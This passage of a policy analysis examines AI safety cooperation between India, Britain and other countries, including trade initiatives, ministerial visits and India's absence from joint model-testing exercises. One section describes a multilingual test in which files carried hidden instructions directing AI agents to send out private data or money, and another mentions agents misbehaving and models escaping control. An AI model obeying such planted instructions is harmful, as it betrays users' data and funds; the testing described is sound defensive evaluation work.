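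MPs in the debate also cared about growth. In the extract from Westminster Brief's *UK-India Technology Security Initiative*, one asks whether firms in Strangford, Northern Ireland, can benefit from the telecoms research programme and the telecoms centre. That question is much easier to ask about a programme with a published budget than about the AI centre.

Later meetings had the same emphasis. Under Vision 2035 the two foreign ministers review progress every year, and S. Jaishankar and Yvette Cooper did so in New Delhi on 4 June 2026. Jacob (2026), in *EAM Jaishankar, UK Foreign Secy Cooper launch initiatives on critical minerals*, reported new projects on minerals, education and maritime security. The ministers also explored opportunities in AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, UK Unveil New Initiatives on Critical Minerals, Maritime Security* (2026), but AI did not get its own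 project.

Two weeks later India's High Commissioner in London, P. Kumaran, met Emran Mian, the top civil servant at DSIT. Prokerala's *India, UK discuss advancing collaborations in AI, emerging technologies* (2026) quotes the High Commission's post, which presents AI and the new trade agreement as ways to "drive shared economic growth". The post does not mention testing or safety.

It has also become less clear which British department is responsible. In October Jonathan Reynolds, as Secretary of State for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, held talks in New Delhi on space, nuclear energy and emerging technologies, according to IANS's *India, UK explore cooperation in space, civil nuclear energy and emerging technologies* (2026). In December the Cabinet Office, not DSIT, announced the next AI projects with India. DSIT may have lost some of the work the TSI gave it.

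India and Britain both signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, but its purpose was to protect minerals, chip design and energy networks, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* (2026).

A focus on business can still leave room for safety. Companies that buy AI systems want some assurance that the systems work and will pay for tests that provide it. They are less likely to pay for tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because most of the harm would fall on people who are not their customers. If businesses set the agenda, product reliability will probably get attention and the most serious risks will be left to governments.

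### The AI minister's visit in December 2026

Narayan, by now Britain's AI minister, went to India again in December for a five-day visit to Mumbai and Delhi. On 3 December the British government announced the winners of a competition called the UK–India AI Adoption Accelerator, which pairs British AI developers with Indian companies willing to try their products. The Cabinet Office's *British AI innovators team up with leading Indian tech firms* (2026) lists four pilots:

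- Disseqt AI will work with CRED, an Indian financial technology company, on stress-testing, monitoring and governing AI agents
- Exception, from Edinburgh, will try out agents for regulated industries such as finance with Infosys
- Vortex IQ will test a tool at HCL that looks for money a company has earned but failed to collect
- Network Science will connect more than 100 of a company's systems with several AI models, also with HCL

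The Disseqt trial is the one directly linked to AI safety. Disseqt is an "AI assurance" company, meaning it sells evidence that other companies' AI systems behave as they should. An AI agent carries out tasks with little supervision, and at a financial company it might have access to customers' data or be able to start a payment. Stress-testing means giving the agent difficult or hostile situations before it is given important work, and monitoring means watching what it does afterwards.

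The project between CRED and Disseqt is useful and, on the public record, is the first named project under the TSI about testing how AI behaves. But it involves two companies and covers only one company's uses of AI. The Cabinet Office did not mention a budget, an end date or any plan to publish the results. If the companies do not share their findings, neither government will learn much that it could use elsewhere.

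The two governments also launched a youth hackathon with Eros Innovation, an Indian AI and media company. Teams of British and Indian students will build "practical, responsible AI tools for industry", and applications open in 2027. The hackathon is somewhat similar to the 2024 bias challenges, but it does not focus on bias.

webindia123's *UK, India focusing on semiconductor, AI security partnerships* reports an interview with Narayan at the Global Technology Summit in Delhi, in which the minister named three priorities for the partnership: semiconductors, AI adoption and AI security. Narayan said that Britain had "led the way" on AI security, that India had deep interests in it, and that "I think we can do a lot more together". Narayan probably meant testing models as well as protecting chips and ports, since Britain is best known in this field for its AI Security Institute. The hope of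 doing more suggests that the two countries have not done very much yet.

The minister also wanted G20 countries to agree on technical standards for AI "guardrails", the limits that developers build into their systems, and thought Britain and India could lead the effort. That would revive the 2024 promise about the G20. Post-quantum cryptography, encryption that should withstand attack by quantum computers, was another possible subject for joint work.

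There was no public record by 6 December of an agreement on AI security, or of any other signed AI agreement from the visit.

### What outside groups recommended

Two groups gave the governments detailed advice on the TSI in 2025, and AI safety was a small part of it. Chaudhuri, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2025) wrote *The India-United Kingdom Technology and Security Initiative* for Carnegie India after a closed meeting with 60 officials, scientists, investors and others. They worried that civil servants were driving the TSI without a clear political reason for it, and that it would turn into an ordinary science exchange. Their six recommendations covered a dialogue on strategic trade, workshops on export controls, technology centres, funding, startups, and closer ties between the TSI and India's national technology programmes.

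None of these is specifically about AI safety. The last comes closest, because Chaudhuri and colleagues had the IndiaAI Mission in mind as one of the programmes, and the IndiaAI Safety Institute is part of that mission. Connecting the mission to the TSI would have given the institute a place in the TSI, but there is no public sign that the governments did this. Another idea, funded joint challenges for startups, could have included problems in AI safety. The Accelerator is similar but has a commercial purpose.

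The advice from techUK and the Confederation of Indian Industry was closer to the point. They saw the lack of "mutually recognised AI assurance mechanisms" as a barrier to trade, since a company that had shown its system to be safe in one country could not be sure that this would count in the other. They wanted the joint centre to work with the existing working group, academics and industry experts on compatible approaches to governance, based on three principles:

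- efforts to reduce risk should be in proportion to the harm that a particular use could cause
- the focus should be on preventing "demonstrated and systemic" harms
- responsibility should fall on whoever is best able to manage the risk

These principles are sensible for a bank or hospital buying software, and they also suit the companies that wrote them. A focus on demonstrated harms would give low priority to dangers not yet seen in practice, such as a model escaping human control. Looking for such dangers early is a large part of the British institute's purpose.

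The governments have taken up the commercial part of this advice. In December 2026 they introduced the joint accelerators, pilot projects and hackathons that techUK had asked for, though they did not credit techUK with the idea. The proposals on assurance have fared worse. There is no public record that the joint centre has worked on compatible governance, that India and Britain accept each other's assurance, or that anyone has built the bias platform.

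Neither group proposed a role for the British or Indian safety institute, although both institutes existed by then.

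## Has the IndiaAI Safety Institute worked with its American and British counterparts?

There is no public record of the IndiaAI Safety Institute working with the UK AI Security Institute or the American centre, whether through an agreement, a joint research project or a shared model test. The known contacts are between ministers, diplomats and ministries. India is also not listed as a member of the international network in which the British and American bodies work with other countries. Staff may have been in touch privately, and a parliamentary answer or ministry notice could mention contacts not reported elsewhere.

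### Contacts on record

| Level of contact | With the British institute | With the American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance at the same meetings | Likely at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but unconfirmed | Possible at the same summit, but unconfirmed |
| Direct talks | None on record between the institutes, though ministers and senior officials have met | None on record, though MeitY and the State Department have met |
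| Signed agreement between institutes | None on record | None on record |
| Joint research or model testing | None on record | None on record |

The institutes had their best chance to meet at the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members of the international network planned to gather there to compare lessons and agree on priorities. Indian officials could easily have met the British and American testers, but there seems to be no public list of who attended the network's meeting.

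Abhishek Singh, a leader of the IndiaAI Mission, said at the summit that the British institute was "doing some work" on testing models in different languages, as was the OECD, according to a transcript in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). He wanted more countries to have access to such tools and studies. He did not mention a joint project with the IndiaAI Safety Institute.

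The direct talks between British and Indian ministers were about telecoms, not cooperation between the safety institutes. AI Spectrum India's *India–UK strengthen AI and telecom partnership* reports that Narayan and Pemmasani Chandra Sekhar, India's junior communications minister, discussed AI in telecoms networks and standards for 6G when they met during the summit. On the American side, the working group on AI security proposed in November 2026 would belong to Pax Silica, not to the institutes.

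The British institute does make agreements with its counterparts. It and the American institute agreed to jointly test advanced models, share research and access to models, and transfer expert staff, according to the UK AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. Britain also has AI safety agreements with Canada, Australia and Singapore. MDDI's *New Singapore UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* announced the agreement with Singapore, which covers research, information sharing and best practices.

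### India and the international network

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the European Union and ten countries agreed to launch a network of AI safety institutes. India attended the summit and joined a broader ministerial statement on AI safety by 27 countries and the EU. The network began work that November with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

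In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members were the same as at the start. There is no public record that India has since joined, applied to join or attended as an observer.

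India's institute could not have attended when the network launched because it did not exist yet. But a country did not need a finished institute to be a member. The network also admits other offices with a government mandate, and Australia, a founding member, was still setting up its institute in May 2026.

Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, complained at the Delhi summit that developing countries had "always been excluded" from the conversation about AI safety. He said Kenya was the only developing country in the network. It isn't clear whether India wanted to join and could not, or preferred to stay out.

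### Joint tests in Hindi and Telugu

There is no public record of India taking part in any joint testing exercise run by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise, a trial run on a single model in November 2024, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The second tested whether models keep to safety rules in different languages. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists nine participants, not including India or the United States.

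The same nine ran the third exercise, which tested AI agents. It matters more for India because the languages included Hindi and Telugu. The network published results in July 2025, when it met in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Britain led the part on cybersecurity, and Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

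For the fraud and leakage tests described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the testers translated 156 English tasks, mostly from public test sets, into eight other languages. They gave the tasks to two models, along with simulated tools such as a file reader. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as another person's chat history. In others, the request was innocent, but a file contained a hidden instruction to send out private data or money. In a third type, the request was ambiguous, such as a request to email someone who shares a name with other contacts.

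A model passed if it refused the harmful request, ignored the hidden instruction, or handled the ambiguous task without causing harm. Averaged across the languages, the larger model passed about 46% of the time and the smaller one about 23%. Overall, pass rates were slightly higher in English, but not for both models or for every type of risk.

Two other models also graded the results, and the testers compared their grades with those of human reviewers. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the automated graders were usually too lenient. This is a practical problem for India because automated grading is cheaper than human review for testing a model at scale. When the task was in Telugu, one of the tested models replied in Telugu only about half the time.

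These numbers are rough because each model attempted each task only once per language and translation errors broke some of the tools. The main purpose was to improve testing methods. Still, institutes from other countries did research close to what IndiaAI wants from its own institute, and they also supplied the people who checked the Hindi and Telugu results.

### The British partnership with Canada

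On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed their May 2024 partnership on AI safety. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) names the two countries' institutes and commits them to cooperate. The table compares its terms with what India has.

| Britain and Canada | India and Britain | India and the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation between named institutes | None on record | None on record |
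| Regular exchanges on advanced AI abilities, new risks and evaluation methods | None on record, though Narayan hoped in December 2026 for more joint work on AI security | None on record |
| Possible staff exchanges | None on record between institutes | None on record between institutes, though the TRUST Fellowship sends American researchers to Indian universities |
| Possible coordinated evaluations | None on record | None on record |
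| Work on compatible standards for AI security | The TSI promised compatible governance frameworks, with no public result | iCET promised common standards and benchmarks, and TRUST left them out |
| Sharing sensitive reports, partly through Five Eyes channels | India is not a member of Five Eyes | India is not a member of Five Eyes |
| Sharing lessons on domestic resilience | None on record | None on record |

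Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. India would need another channel for secret material, but nothing else in the Canadian partnership depends on the alliance.

In the text, Britain and Canada promise only to "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, the same verb that weakens much of the TSI. But their institutes had already tested models together in the network, so the promise builds on publicly documented work. The British agreement with Australia is similar. According to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), the two institutes will share expertise on new AI abilities and risks and on the best ways to test systems.

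### What India has agreed with Japan

India has made commitments on AI testing with Japan that are more direct than anything in the TSI or TRUST. In 2026, after officials held the first India–Japan AI Strategic Dialogue in April, prime ministers Narendra Modi and Sanae Takaichi emphasised the need for closer cooperation on "AI model evaluation, capability assessment, guidelines, tools, and benchmarks" in PMIndia's *India-Japan Joint Statement on cooperation in the field of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

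The two leaders also discussed advanced models that are good at hacking. They wanted decisions about these models' testing, access and release to take account of the "legitimate cyber-defense needs of responsible partners". India presumably fears that a few countries will get the best defensive tools while others face the attacks.

The statement encourages "relevant institutions" to work together through the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and benchmarks announced at the Delhi summit, but it does not name either country's safety institute. The memorandums that the leaders welcomed concern language models and support for AI companies, not safety testing. Still, Japan helped lead the network's second exercise and would be a natural choice to bring India into a later one.

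### Explanations for the gap

The United States has shifted its focus from safety to standards and competitiveness, which partly explains the lack of bilateral work with India. It led the first joint testing exercise but was absent from the second, whose results came out three weeks after President Trump took office. It still does some joint testing, and tested Kimi K3 with Britain in July 2026, but the American centre's small budget leaves little for a new partner. None of this explains why India has no agreement with the British institute, which made or renewed two other agreements in 2026.

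Different priorities are a less convincing explanation than they first appear. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), drafted by a committee that MeitY set up, call for a risk framework specific to India and based on evidence of actual harm. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) thought India was more immediately concerned with wider adoption and managing its consequences than with the most advanced models. The British institute does spend much of its effort on such models, but the network tested for fraud and leaked bank details, which are everyday harms, in two Indian languages. The network's members also agree that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, as Singh asked in Delhi.

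India wanted its own approach before the institute existed. Chaudhuri (2024), in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, described two camps. One thought an Indian institute could give developing countries a say in global norms and provide testing skills that the government lacked. The other feared another bureaucracy and asked whether India was considering the idea only because "the 'West' wants it". Chaudhuri proposed building something different, perhaps at a leading technical university, with cheap computing power and labs for work on problems such as farming, water and health. Researchers from Kenya, Nauru, Germany and the United States could work there.

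This plan would still have let India work with other institutes. According to Mondaq's *India's AI Safety Institute*, participants in a consultation on the Indian institute thought joining the international network was essential, although some warned against copying Western methods without adapting them. Sahiba (2024), in *India's AI Safety Institute*, also wanted the institute to be a bridge between rich and developing countries.

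India has since worked more visibly with developing countries. At the Delhi summit, Singh promised the IndiaAI Mission's support for the new Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, a group of research and civil society organisations that plans to build multilingual benchmarks and test AI tools in health care. Its work could help the IndiaAI Safety Institute, but the network does not replace contact between governments. Advanced models are easier to test with the developer's cooperation, and the British and American institutes already have working relationships with the main developers.

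Limited capacity is probably the main explanation. Joint testing needs people to translate tasks, run models and check the results, and it is not clear how many the Indian institute has. In November 2025, ten months after Vaishnaw announced the institute, the governance guidelines still recommended that it "should be resourced" to provide technical expertise. IndiaAI's page about the institute gives no budget or staff numbers. The contact address there for prospective partners appears to belong to a MeitY fellow working on GPAI, which may indicate a small staff.

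Concern about testing grew in India in the autumn of 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents misbehaved. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported a renewed debate about binding oversight and independent testing. Ravindran and Joshi (2026), in *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, called for independent checks on AI systems and tiered rules for access. Ravindran heads the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Experts in Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) wanted Indian rules on deepfakes, cyberattacks and other risks.

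The most pointed criticism came on 1 October 2026 in a Hindustan Times opinion article, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*. It warned that if India waited, others would define AI safety for the developing world and India would "inherit their answers". India had officially had an institute for 20 months by then, so the headline implies that the existing body did not count as one or that few people had noticed it.

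There is no public record of an official reply to the critics. Earlier documents suggest the government's position is that the institute exists and has a role. In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau listed it among the new institutions that would balance innovation with safeguards. In an earlier foreword to the governance guidelines, Krishnan, of MeitY, went further, writing that the institute provides the expertise to "perform safety testing". A published test of one widely used model in Hindi would answer the critics better than another description of the institute's role, and would give British and American testers results to compare with their own.
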